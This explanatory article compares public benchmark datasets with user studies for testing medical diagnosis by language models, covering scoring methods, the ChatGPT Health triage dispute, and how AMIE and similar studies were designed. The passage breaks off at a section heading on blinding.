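# Testing medical diagnosis by language models: user studies with patients and clinicians compared with public benchmark datasets

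## What are benchmark tests and user studies of diagnosis by language models?

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large collections of writing, that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and both patients and doctors type symptoms into them to find out what an illness might be. Researchers test these diagnoses in two main ways. In a benchmark test, they run the model on a fixed public set of medical questions or cases and score its answers by an agreed method. In a user study, patients, lay people or clinicians use the model, and the researchers measure what these users do, decide or report.

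A language model cannot physically examine a patient or order a scan. It works from the text people give it and, in newer systems, from images. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that identical input can produce different output and that the phrasing of a request can affect performance, so they suggest running each case several times.

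### One case, from complaint to score

Anna, an invented patient, is 46 and has had a sore, swollen left calf for two days. She tells a chatbot that her leg feels tight and asks whether she has pulled something. A doctor would write up the same complaint something like this: "Woman of 46, two days of pain and swelling in the left calf, thirteen-hour flight six days ago, takes the combined contraceptive pill, calf tender and more than 3 cm wider than the right, no fever, no chest pain, no breathlessness." A write-up that testers use in place of a real patient is called a vignette. This one contains a measurement and several negative findings that Anna never typed, and someone with medical training has already picked out the relevant details.

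A model given the vignette might list five possible conditions, with the most likely first: a calf strain, a burst cyst behind the knee, deep vein thrombosis (a clot in one of the leg's deep veins), a skin infection, and an inflamed vein near the surface. This ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms is called a differential diagnosis. Doctors use one to avoid overlooking dangerous conditions and to decide which tests to order. Because the list includes deep vein thrombosis, Anna's doctor orders an ultrasound scan, which shows a clot. Deep vein thrombosis becomes the reference diagnosis, the one that testers count as correct.

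The usual score for such lists is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first k entries. Anna's list is a miss at top-1 and a hit at top-3 and top-5. Suppose that, for ten patients, the reference diagnosis comes first on four lists, second or third on three, fourth or fifth on one, and is missing from two. The same answers then give a top-1 accuracy of 40%, a top-3 accuracy of 70% and a top-5 accuracy of 80%, so readers need to know k to interpret a reported accuracy.

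Scoring also requires deciding whether "blood clot in the leg" and "deep vein thrombosis" are the same answer. In *DiagnosisArena* (2025), a benchmark of diagnostic reasoning, OpenAI's model GPT-4o labels each answer identical, relevant or irrelevant, and only identical answers count. In *H-DDx* (2025), Lim, Kim and colleagues object that the judging model's criteria for a match are hidden and can change with the model or the prompt. They also object to all-or-nothing scoring, under which a list of other respiratory infections for a patient with influenza scores zero, the same as a list containing migraine. Their metric places every diagnosis on the tree of ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, and gives partial credit for shared branches. When they scored 22 models on 730 synthetic cases, the change of metric moved MediPhi, a medically trained model, from 20th place to second.

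Partial credit has a weakness in cases like Anna's. An inflamed surface vein is usually minor, while a deep clot can travel to the lungs and kill. Because the two conditions are close together on the tree, mistaking one for the other can still earn partial credit.

The reference diagnosis can also be unreliable. Anna had a decisive scan, but many patients never get one. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a study at a large public hospital in Johannesburg, compares results across three reference diagnoses, which come from an expert panel, the ward and a senior panel that breaks ties. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) holds that assessors should judge a differential on the information available at the moment of decision, not on what doctors confirmed later. Under that rule, a reasonable list can be excused even if it turned out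 wrong. The list above still fails, because the flight, the pill and the swelling were all recorded before the scan and made a clot more likely than a strain. Test cases can also include facts learned after the decision, which McKinney and colleagues call temporal leakage. For example, a vignette that mentioned Anna's new blood-thinning tablets would give the answer away.

Another outcome, which may be the most important one for Anna, is disposition, the level of care that someone chooses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Hers should be a doctor's appointment the same day, or an ambulance if she becomes short of breath. Top-k accuracy doesn't measure disposition, and a person can get the diagnosis wrong but the disposition right, or the reverse. Anna might believe she has a pulled muscle and still see a doctor that afternoon, or read the word "clot" and decide to wait until after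 the weekend.

### Who takes part

Standalone accuracy is the model's score when it receives the full vignette and answers alone. Assisted accuracy is the accuracy of the final answer a person gives after using the model. Assisted accuracy depends heavily on who that person is, which varies considerably between studies.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE, a conversational system from Google, with real patients who had urgent concerns at an academic primary care practice. The patients described their own problems by text chat rather than following a script, and AMIE took their history and offered possible diagnoses. The correct diagnoses were not yet known during the chats, so the researchers had to wait for the clinic's final diagnoses before scoring AMIE's.

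A lay participant has no medical training and usually no medical complaint either. They read a description of Anna's situation, consult the chatbot as if they were Anna, and report what they think is wrong and where they would go for help. The researchers know the reference diagnosis in advance and can give the same case to hundreds of people, as an Oxford study of 1,298 people did. However, the participants feel no pain, and they know about the flight only because the description mentions it.

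Patient actors are trained people who play a patient from a script, so that each doctor or model under test meets much the same patient. For example, the script might tell the actor to mention a flight when asked about travel. A simulated patient is a language model instructed to play the part, and it costs less than an actor. McKinney and colleagues list both as ways to generate realistic conversations for a benchmark, and add that simulated users typically need separate validation.

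Clinicians take part in these studies in two roles, which papers do not always distinguish. Some use the model, as Anna's doctor might by reading its list before deciding on the scan, and a trial can compare doctors who have a model with doctors who do not. Other clinicians only judge answers. For *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), eight physicians wrote analyses of nine cases, and 37 other physicians evaluated and ranked the human and model answers. The researchers chose many evaluators over many cases because they were studying how physicians perceive the models. A judge who does not know whether a person or a model wrote an answer is called a blinded rater. Rankings like those in this study are good evidence of how doctors see the answers, but they do not show whether any of the 37 would have diagnosed Anna better with the model.

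### A table of scores, then a smaller test

Papers that introduce a medical model often present a table of scores on public datasets, followed by a smaller test with patients or experts. *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) follows this layout closely. Its model, DxDirector-7B, starts from a patient's vague complaint, determines step by step what information it needs next, and involves a physician only for what software cannot do, such as a physical examination or a blood test. In Anna's case, it would start from her tight leg and have to request the calf measurement and the scan.

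The researchers had to convert public cases into that form. GPT-4o extracted the clinical facts from each case and rewrote the opening as a vague complaint. During the test, another GPT-4o program played the physician and released facts from the record on request. A smaller OpenAI model checked whether the final answer matched the dataset's.

| Public dataset | Cases | Purpose in the paper | DxDirector-7B's accuracy |
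|---|---|---|---|
| RareArena (case summaries from medical journals) | 22,901 | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 36.23% |
| ClinicalBench (real hospital cases, 150 diseases) | 1,500 | Routine practice across departments | 63.46% |
| US Medical Licensing Examination questions | 1,273 | Twelve clinical tasks, including treatment and prevention | 50.88% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* case series | 344 | Complex, instructive cases | 38.4% |

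RareArena supplies 88% of the 26,018 cases in the four sets, so most of the cases are rare diseases. DxDirector-7B scored higher overall than every other model tested on each dataset, including much larger commercial models of the time. On the journal's case series, the paper compares the model's 38.4% with 32.5% for human physicians. The physicians' score comes from earlier research, and they did not work from the converted cases, so the comparison is loose.

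The smaller test used the records of 160 inpatients in nine departments of one top-tier Chinese hospital. The researchers intended it to show how well DxDirector-7B would perform in real diagnosis and how often its diagnosis could replace a specialist's. Two GPT-4o programs replayed what the patients and doctors had done according to the records, and the competing models questioned these programs. Specialists diagnosed the same cases separately. Two language models then scored, from 0 to 10, how well each model's diagnosis matched the specialist's, and an automatic judge decided whether it could replace the specialist's. The judge decided that DxDirector-7B's diagnosis could do so in 75% of cardiovascular cases, 60% to 66.7% of cases in five other departments, and no more than 50% in dermatology and general surgery. Each department had only about 18 cases, so a single patient can change its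 rate by more than five percentage points.

The abstract attributes the claim about replacing specialists to "expert evaluations". In the scoring, however, experts only supplied the reference diagnoses, and software compared the models' answers with them. *DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature Communications*, added a check in which three physicians reviewed a random tenth of the test cases. The physicians and the software ranked the competing models in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means identical order). This version also acknowledges that inpatients at one elite hospital may not represent primary care patients well.

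No patient or doctor used DxDirector-7B in the main experiments, either on the public datasets or on the 160 hospital cases. The hospital test is therefore closer to a second, private benchmark made from real records than to a user study, even though the paper puts it where a user study would go. The label "real-world" fits the records but not the conversation, because a program that replays a chart will not forget a detail, such as a flight, or misunderstand a question about it.

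The journal version also tests its safety alarm, a program that monitors for emergencies and hands control to a physician, on both public cases and patients. Xu and colleagues altered 500 public cases to include dangers, and the alarm caught 98.59% of the dangerous ones. They then tried it on ten critically ill emergency patients, and it caught all ten.

### The trade-off between cases and users

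A benchmark run needs little besides computing time, so it can cover tens of thousands of written patient cases, including rare diseases. A study with real users needs a willing participant for every session, ethical approval, safety monitoring and, if the patients are real, a confirmed diagnosis, which may take weeks. User studies therefore cover few cases, though they include the users that benchmarks leave out.

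Most studies of language models in clinical medicine use simulated scenarios or exam-style tasks instead of data from real patients. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, sorted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. They counted 1,857 that used simulated scenarios, 1,704 that used exam-style tasks and 1,048 that used data from real patients. Only 19 of the studies with real patient data were prospective randomised trials, which assign participants by chance and follow them forward in time. At least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30.

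Exam scores are also a poor guide to performance on harder tests, even when no user is involved. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 39 medical benchmarks and notes that models now routinely beat humans on licensing exams. *MTDiag* (2026), which introduces a dataset of diagnostic conversations, cites that review as finding that scores fall from as much as 90% on knowledge questions to roughly 45% on practice-based diagnostic tasks.

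Adding another 20,000 vignettes to a benchmark would give a more precise estimate of a model's standalone accuracy, but it would not add any patients who leave out a long flight that raised their risk of a blood clot. A study of thirty clinic patients might well include someone who leaves out a detail like that, but quite possibly nobody with a clot.

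## What does a score on a public medical dataset measure?

A score on a public dataset is usually the share of items on which a model's answer matches the answer key. How well that share measures diagnostic ability depends on what information the model receives and what kind of answer it may give, and commonly used datasets differ widely on both.

### Exam questions

MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass to practise in the United States. One question describes a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has had burning on urination for a day. It includes her temperature and the finding that she has no tenderness over the kidneys, and the model must choose one of four antibiotics to treat her. The answer key lists nitrofurantoin, and only an answer that matches the key counts as correct. A model that guesses at random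 scores about 25%.

This item is a question about treatment and doesn't test diagnosis much. All four options are antibiotics, which shows that the woman has an infection. Someone has also already examined her and recorded the negative finding that makes a kidney infection unlikely.

Microsoft researchers raised GPT-4's MedQA score above 90% in 2023 with a prompting method called Medprompt, which left stronger models little room to improve. Small models have more room. *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation* lists five, each with about 8 billion parameters, that score between 48.56% and 62.93%. McKinney and colleagues accept exam questions as an early signal of a model's ability but think they test factual recall better than usefulness in practice. In the Oxford study of 1,298 people, models' scores on matched MedQA questions did not predict how well people did with the same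 models.

### Synthetic patients

Fansi Tchango and colleagues released DDXPlus in 2022. It contains about 1.3 million patients that a computer program generated from a medical knowledge base covering 49 conditions. Each patient record lists an age, a sex, symptoms and medical history. The reference diagnosis is certain because the program started from it, but the patients vary only as much as the program's rules allow.

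Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, tested five small open models on 500 of these patients. Each prompt listed 2 to 20 candidate diagnoses, and the model had to return the letter of one. Accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 74.0%. The researchers then hid different combinations of fields to find out which ones changed a model's preference. Some patients with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, had a field that named the disease in their family history. Without that field, one model, Qwen, still chose the right diagnosis but with much less confidence, and another, BioMistral, switched to a wrong one.

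Five medical reviewers judged 130 of the strongest effects and rejected 11 as clinically invalid. All 11 came from a group the researchers had already flagged because findings marked as absent seemed to count in favour of a diagnosis. In one, the entry "no recent travel" made a model more confident of an asthma attack. The researchers had deliberately included many suspicious effects in the sample, so 11 in 130 does not give an overall error rate. These cases show that a model's choice can rest partly on evidence that a doctor would ignore, which cannot be seen from an accuracy figure.

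### Published hard cases

Since 1923 the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published case conferences, in which an expert works through a difficult case in front of colleagues. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes CPC-Bench, a set of 47,648 questions made from 7,102 of these conferences. Its ten tasks include listing a differential diagnosis, planning tests, finding the right research paper and reading medical images. On the text tasks, the researchers' own system, CaBot, which searches medical abstracts before it answers, scored 81%. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 76%.

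Tests that draw on these conferences have usually given the model the whole presentation at once. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper, converted 304 cases into step-by-step encounters. The model starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a single diagnosis. One case opens with a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina who has a fever, respiratory failure, shadows on his chest images, and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood.

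A second language model, called the Gatekeeper, has the full article and releases a finding only when the first model makes a specific request. If the article doesn't mention a test, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result. The researchers added this rule because, in pilot runs, the reply "Not Available" revealed which lines of inquiry were unproductive. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight, none of which leaked the diagnosis.

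A third model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or higher counts as correct. To score 4, a diagnosis must name the right core disease, and any error must be small enough to leave treatment largely unchanged. For Anna, the invented patient with the swollen calf, "deep vein thrombosis" would probably score 4 if the answer key also named the vein. Each case also has a cost, which is $300 per physician visit plus the price of every test ordered.

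Microsoft's own system for this test, MAI-DxO, instructs one language model to play a panel of five doctors with different jobs. For example, one keeps the list of likely diagnoses, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. Running on o3, the panel diagnosed 81.9% of the cases correctly at an average cost of $4,735. With a simple prompt and no panel, o3 reached 78.6% at $7,850, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The panel improved the accuracy of weaker models more, and the average gain across models was 11 percentage points.

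Nori and colleagues also recruited 21 generalist physicians, who worked on the 56 most recent cases through the same text interface without search engines. The physicians averaged 19.9%, and the best of them scored 41%. The paper therefore describes its system as four times as accurate as physicians. When the work appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026, the claim had been reduced to more than twice as accurate, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the scores behind that claim, which were 83% for MAI-DxO, 22% for physicians without textbooks and online references, and 36% for physicians with them.

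Most of the change in the headline result thus comes from letting doctors look things up, as they would at work. Even in the fairer comparison, the system is tested against generalists working alone, on cases they would often refer to a specialist.

### Hospital records

MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, is a collection of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The records contain notes, laboratory values and scan reports that staff produced while treating patients. Researchers have to build their own tests from them.

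In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (2024), Hager and colleagues tested language models on the records of 2,400 patients with one of four common causes of abdominal pain, such as appendicitis. A model read the patient's history, requested examinations, blood tests and scans, and then gave a diagnosis, which the researchers compared with the one in the record. Language models had already done very well on licensing exams, but the models in this study diagnosed significantly worse than physicians. The models also didn't follow treatment guidelines, had trouble interpreting laboratory results, and were sensitive to the order in which they received information.

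Hager's team tested open models from the Llama 2 generation, so its results are weak evidence about models in 2026. The study is still a good historical example of models doing worse on hospital records than their exam scores suggested.

More recent results on real emergency patients favour the models. Brodeur and colleagues, in a study published in *Science* in April 2026, tested OpenAI's o1 on physicians' reasoning tasks. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the researchers, from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess, included patients whom the hospital's emergency department had already treated. They graded the model's diagnosis at three points, from the first assessment on arrival to admission. In early emergency cases, the model gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one about 67% of the time, compared with roughly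 50% to 55% for physicians, according to a *Science* news report reposted by HumanProgress.

A score on these records is stronger evidence than an exam score, because nobody chose the facts in them to teach a lesson. But the model still worked from text that clinicians had written after seeing the patient, and its answers did not affect anyone's care. A summary for doctors, epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), recommends treating such models as adjuncts until researchers have tested them prospectively.

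### Conversations with physician-written criteria

Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. Rather than a single correct answer, each conversation has criteria for what a good or bad reply would contain, written by a group of 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and another language model decides which ones the reply meets.

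Suppose a physician wrote four criteria for Anna's first message. A reply earns 9 points for telling her to see a doctor today, 7 for naming breathlessness as a reason to call an ambulance, and 4 for asking about recent travel. It loses 8 for assuring her that she has pulled a muscle. The maximum is 20, so a reply that tells her to see a doctor today and asks about travel gets 13 points, or 65%. A reply that tells her to see a doctor today but assures her that she has pulled a muscle gets 1 point, or 5%.

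At release, o3 had the highest HealthBench score, 60%. OpenAI published two variants at the same time. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations on which models did poorly, and HealthBench Consensus keeps only criteria that several physicians agreed on. A HealthBench score measures how closely a reply matches what physicians wanted to read, which only partly overlaps with diagnosis. A reply can score well without naming any disease, and the benchmark does not measure what a patient would do after reading it.

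### What pushes a score up or down

*MTDiag* cites a review by Gong and colleagues in which models scored half as high on practice-based tasks as on knowledge questions. Practice-based tests often replace multiple-choice questions with open answers and partial information, so the same model would probably score lower on them even if its medical knowledge were unchanged. The drop therefore doesn't show that models lose half their ability outside exams.

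A score can be too high because the model saw the test during training. This is a particular risk with published case reports and with benchmarks that have been public for years, like MedQA. Some evidence suggests that scores on the case conferences are not inflated in this way. Most of Microsoft's 56 newest cases appeared after the tested models' training data ended, and the models did about as well on these 56 as on the older cases. Buckley and colleagues also found similar performance on newer cases. This evidence does not carry over to later models, whose training data may include articles that were new in 2025.

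Models also do better when they have complete information. Buckley and colleagues split 377 conferences into successive events, about eight per case, and gave models the events one at a time. After the first event, o3 had the correct diagnosis somewhere on its list in 27% of cases. By the fifth, its accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points. A benchmark that supplies the full write-up therefore measures the end of the diagnostic process, when someone has already decided which questions to ask and which tests to run. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a related finding by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues that models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at producing a differential.

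Some case write-ups mention the correct diagnosis. CaBot, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, read 72 referral letters for patients whose cases earlier doctors had not solved. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct broad category of disease for 50 of them (69%), the figure given in the paper's abstract. For the 26 letters that did not mention the diagnosis, the list included the correct category for only 10 (38%). The lower figure better indicates how much the system would help when a patient's doctors have no idea what is wrong.

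The mix of diseases in a dataset also affects the score. Suppose a model recognises 90% of calf strains and 40% of clots. On a dataset with equal numbers of each, it scores 65%. In a clinic where 95 of every 100 patients with a sore calf have a strain and the other five have a clot, it would score 87.5% but still miss six in ten clots.

Microsoft's hard cases include no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO finds a disease that isn't there. The *Science* version of the paper added a set of more typical emergency department cases. According to EconoTimes, MAI-DxO scored 80% on these and physicians scored 47%, a much smaller gap than on the hard cases.

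Answer options can give a model hints, as the four antibiotics do. They can also lower its score by forcing it to reduce careful advice to one letter. A dispute in 2026 centred on this second effect.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested the chatbot's triage advice, meaning where to seek care and how quickly. Clinicians wrote 60 vignettes covering 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers ran each in 16 variations, for 960 responses. The variations changed details such as the patient's race or gender, or whether a relative played the symptoms down.

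The chatbot correctly triaged classic emergencies such as stroke. But in 52% of the cases classed as emergencies in the researchers' key, it recommended less urgent care than the key required. For example, it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When family or friends minimised the symptoms in borderline cases, the odds that the chatbot's recommendation changed were almost 12 times as high, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

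Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, questioned how much of the 52% came from the test itself. The original prompts required the chatbot to rely only on the information in the message and, even if it would normally ask a question first, to choose one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to an emergency department now.

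Fraile Navarro's team tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations. The team kept the clinical facts the same and changed the wording, the answer format, or both. For the patient-style wording, a language model rewrote each vignette as a message from a patient, and a physician checked that the facts and the urgency had not changed. When the models answered in prose, two language models converted the advice into an answer letter.

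| Wording and answer format | Correct on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four clear emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message, prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six points, but the highest under-triage rate for emergencies was three times the lowest. The under-triage rates depend on only four of the 60 vignettes, the ones with D as their sole correct answer. Two describe diabetic ketoacidosis and two describe a severe asthma attack, with one of each pair including test results. Each vignette had 16 variations, giving 64 responses. The original 52% is 33 under-triaged responses out of those 64, and 28 of the 33 concerned asthma.

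In the patient-style prose answers, every label that counted as under-triage was a C, the 24-to-48-hour category. The advice was typically to see a doctor that day, and to go to the emergency department if a home test was high or symptoms returned. The four-letter scale has no letter for same-day care, so the scoring models labelled this advice C. Anna, who needs a doctor the same day, would not fit the scale either.

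The letter format can also make models look less safe. In a separate experiment with a newly written asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it answered in prose. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the 25 letter runs and all 25 prose runs. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

The replication weakens the 52% as an estimate of how often AI models in general miss emergencies, but it does not refute the result for ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test that product, which was not available in their region. They also left out the 16 variations, so they have no evidence against the finding about relatives who minimise symptoms, which may be more worrying for real use. On the unvaried vignettes in Ramaswamy's released data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies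 and answered 80% of all 60 correctly, about as well as the six models.

The replication also cannot show exactly how much of the change comes from scoring. Each format produced fresh answers, so the models' advice may have changed along with the labels it received. According to the title of an earlier version of the paper, format, "not model capability", drives triage failure. The later title's "not only" is more defensible.

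The two teams' evidence also does not establish whether D is the correct answer for the asthma vignettes. In one of them, the patient can still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and the physician who audited the replication did not think an emergency department was the only acceptable answer. That physician rated 20 of 23 sampled responses as safe, which is somewhat reassuring, but this is one person's judgement on a small sample.

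About 60% of the prose answers made the urgency depend on something the model didn't know, such as a blood glucose reading. In addition, 37% asked the patient a question, but neither test let anyone reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose adding a scripted patient who answers the model's questions before it makes a recommendation. They consider this the most important experiment still missing from the field, including from their own work.

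## How is a user study with patients and clinicians designed?

Google researchers had already used scripted patients of the kind that Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), trained actors consulted both AMIE, Google's conversational system, and primary care physicians by text chat, without being told which one they were talking to. Specialist physicians then rated the consultations. The format comes from the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which medical students interview actors at a series of timed stations while examiners mark the students against a checklist. The researchers had to make nearly every decision that a user study involves.

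### The question

A research question should be narrow enough that the results could show that the answer is no. "Is the chatbot good at diagnosis?" is too broad. Suppose one of the cases is Anna, the invented patient with a clot in her calf. One team may want to know whether a chatbot names the clot as often as a doctor does, which requires only actors and an answer key. Another may want to know whether people like Anna reach a doctor sooner if they use the chatbot, which requires participants who make their own decisions and a record of those decisions.

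McKinney and colleagues recommend writing the objective, outcomes and hypotheses into a protocol before the study begins. This stops researchers from measuring many things and then reporting only the ones that came out well. The AMIE study by Tu and colleagues measured 58 aspects of the consultations. If AMIE and the physicians had been equally good on all of them, testing each at the usual 5% level would have produced about three significant differences by chance (58 × 0.05 = 2.9). Tu and colleagues corrected their tests for this, but the 58 ratings are still not independent. One actor fills in 26 of them after a single chat, so a good general impression can raise all 26.

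Choosing the main outcome also involves a trade-off. Death is the most important outcome a study could measure, but many things besides a chatbot affect it. A diagnosis recorded straight after the chat is easier to attribute to the chatbot, but it is weak evidence that patients got better.

### The participants and their complaints

Tu and colleagues recruited 20 board-certified primary care physicians and 20 actors, half of each group in India and half in Canada. The actors were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners who had taken part in such examinations before. In the supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers call them lay participants, which is misleading because people with that training can recognize which details matter for a diagnosis. They acknowledge that the actors may have described their symptoms with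 more structure and clinical detail than patients usually do.

The actors in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2025) worked from 159 scenarios, each with a reference diagnosis and a list of other acceptable ones. Written cases let researchers choose which diseases to cover, but the mix may be very different from the mix in a clinic. In the paper's published peer reviews, one reviewer objected that ruling out disease makes up well over 80% of primary care work on new symptoms, whereas the study seemed to be designed as if every patient were ill. The reviewer feared that people using such a system at home would come to believe they had serious diseases.

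The final paper adds ten scenarios to the version the reviewer first saw, all describing patients with no new worrying diagnosis, such as someone whose constipation has cleared up. AMIE seemed to do better than the physicians on these too, but with only ten cases the difference was not statistically significant. To imitate a clinic, a study would need many versions of Anna's case, most of them with nothing worse than a strained calf.

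When a study uses real patients, researchers don't have to choose the diseases, but diagnoses can be slow and sometimes uncertain, and safety rules exclude many people. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, the later test of AMIE at a Boston clinic, admitted only adults with a single complaint, English as their main language and a device other than a phone. Clinic staff first had to decide that the patient did not need emergency care, and the researchers excluded people with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. Anna might have been excluded too, because a nurse who suspected a clot could have sent her to an emergency department.

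Such rules can also fail unexpectedly. During the chat, two people turned out to want help with a pregnancy-related or mental health problem rather than the complaint on file.

### The comparator

A chatbot's accuracy is hard to interpret unless we know how well people would have done without it. The comparator is what the control group uses, and the choice of comparator can determine the study's result.

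| Comparator | What the comparison can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Whether the chatbot adds to what people already know | Few people with a sore calf and a phone rely on memory alone, so the chatbot looks more useful than it is |
| Web search | Whether the chatbot beats the tool it would probably replace | Search engines now show AI-written answers, so the control group may be using a language model too |
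| Usual resources | What changes when people get the chatbot on top of their present habits | The control group does many different things, which the researchers must record |
| The model alone | Whether the person improves or worsens the model's answer | The model usually gets a complete case, which no patient would type |
| A clinician | Whether the model can do a task that doctors now do | The result depends on which clinicians take part and what they may use |

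The last weakness can be large, as Microsoft's test on hard cases showed when physicians were allowed to look things up. Tu and colleagues chose the comparison with clinicians, who could communicate only by typing.

The Boston study was single-arm, meaning it had no comparison group. This design was reasonable for testing whether AMIE was safe enough to try, but it cannot show that patients fared better than they would have without the system.

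### Randomisation, and who meets what

Random assignment prevents anyone from steering the easier cases towards the chatbot. Researchers can randomise patients, doctors or whole institutions. If they randomise patients, the same doctor sees some patients with the chatbot's list and some without it, and may carry over what she learns. For example, if the chatbot keeps asking about flights, she could start asking all her patients about travel. Her control patients would then benefit too, which would shrink the chatbot's measured effect.

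Randomising by doctor or by institution avoids most of this, but it reduces statistical power because patients of the same doctor tend to get similar care. A trial of ten doctors with a hundred patients each therefore gives less information than a trial of a thousand patients who each have a different doctor.

The next choice is between a parallel design, in which each participant works under one condition, and a crossover design, in which each works under both. Crossover studies need fewer participants because they compare each participant's results under the two conditions, and they work well with actors. In the AMIE study, each of the 159 simulated patients had one consultation with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order so that an actor's growing familiarity with the part would not favour either. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues,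 2025) used the same design for 100 scenarios with three visits each. Every actor completed all three visits once with AMIE and once with one of 21 physicians, with at least 24 hours between visits.

A crossover design, in which each participant takes part under both conditions, works badly for Anna because she can't forget that a chatbot mentioned a clot. Lay participants can take part under both conditions only if they get a different vignette each time.

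The analysis also needs to account for doctors who each see several patients. In the study by Tu and colleagues, 20 physicians held 159 consultations, about eight each, so one physician's habits could affect several cases. The researchers describe statistical tests across the 159 simulated patients but mention no adjustment for this repetition, so the study's uncertainty may be somewhat larger than reported.

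The order of events can also spoil a comparison. In the Boston study, doctors received AMIE's transcript and list of possible diagnoses before they saw the patient, as they would if a clinic used the tool. Their diagnoses were therefore not independent of AMIE's, which matters when researchers compare the two.

### The reference diagnosis

When the case is a vignette, its writer sets the reference diagnosis, so it is available immediately and costs almost nothing. The most common error is leaving out details that would make that diagnosis the only reasonable answer, which is hard for the writer to notice because they already know the answer.

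For real patients, researchers can ask an expert panel to read each record and agree on a diagnosis, including in cases where no decisive test exists. However, the members all read the same notes, so they can make the same mistake, and a confident member can sway the others. Each member should write down an opinion before any discussion, and none should see the model's answer until the panel has finished.

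Researchers can also wait for a disease to show itself before judging the diagnosis. In the Boston study, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit, including later test results and specialists' notes. But many urgent complaints go away, and then nobody orders a test. For 52 of the 98 patients in the analysis, the final diagnosis was presumptive, meaning it rested on a clinician's judgement with no confirming test. The doctors had AMIE's list in advance, so some may have adopted a suggestion from it. If nobody tested that suggestion, the chart review could have counted AMIE as correct partly because the doctor had believed it.

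The cheapest method is to ask patients some weeks later what the problem turned out to be. It reaches people who went to another clinic, whose charts the researchers cannot see. But patients may misremember the name of a disease or never have heard it from their doctor, and those who recovered quickly have little reason to reply. Anna would probably remember "a clot", while someone who had a viral infection might report that it was nothing.

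Treatment decisions are harder to score than diagnoses. Palepu and colleagues point out that two physicians with the same patient and the same information may make different decisions because their circumstances differ. Scoring against a single correct plan would unfairly penalise one of them, so raters need a list of acceptable plans or a set of criteria.

A study also needs a rule for how close an answer must be to the reference diagnosis to count as correct. In the AMIE study by Tu and colleagues, specialists rated answers on a five-step scale from unrelated to exact match. The researchers counted the middle step and above as correct, which includes closely related diagnoses that might have helped. AMIE's lead over the physicians remained significant when the researchers required a closer match, but the accuracy figures depend on the rule. In the Boston study of AMIE, researchers counted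 only the actual diagnosis or something very close to it, so top-k accuracies from the two studies are not directly comparable.

### Blinding

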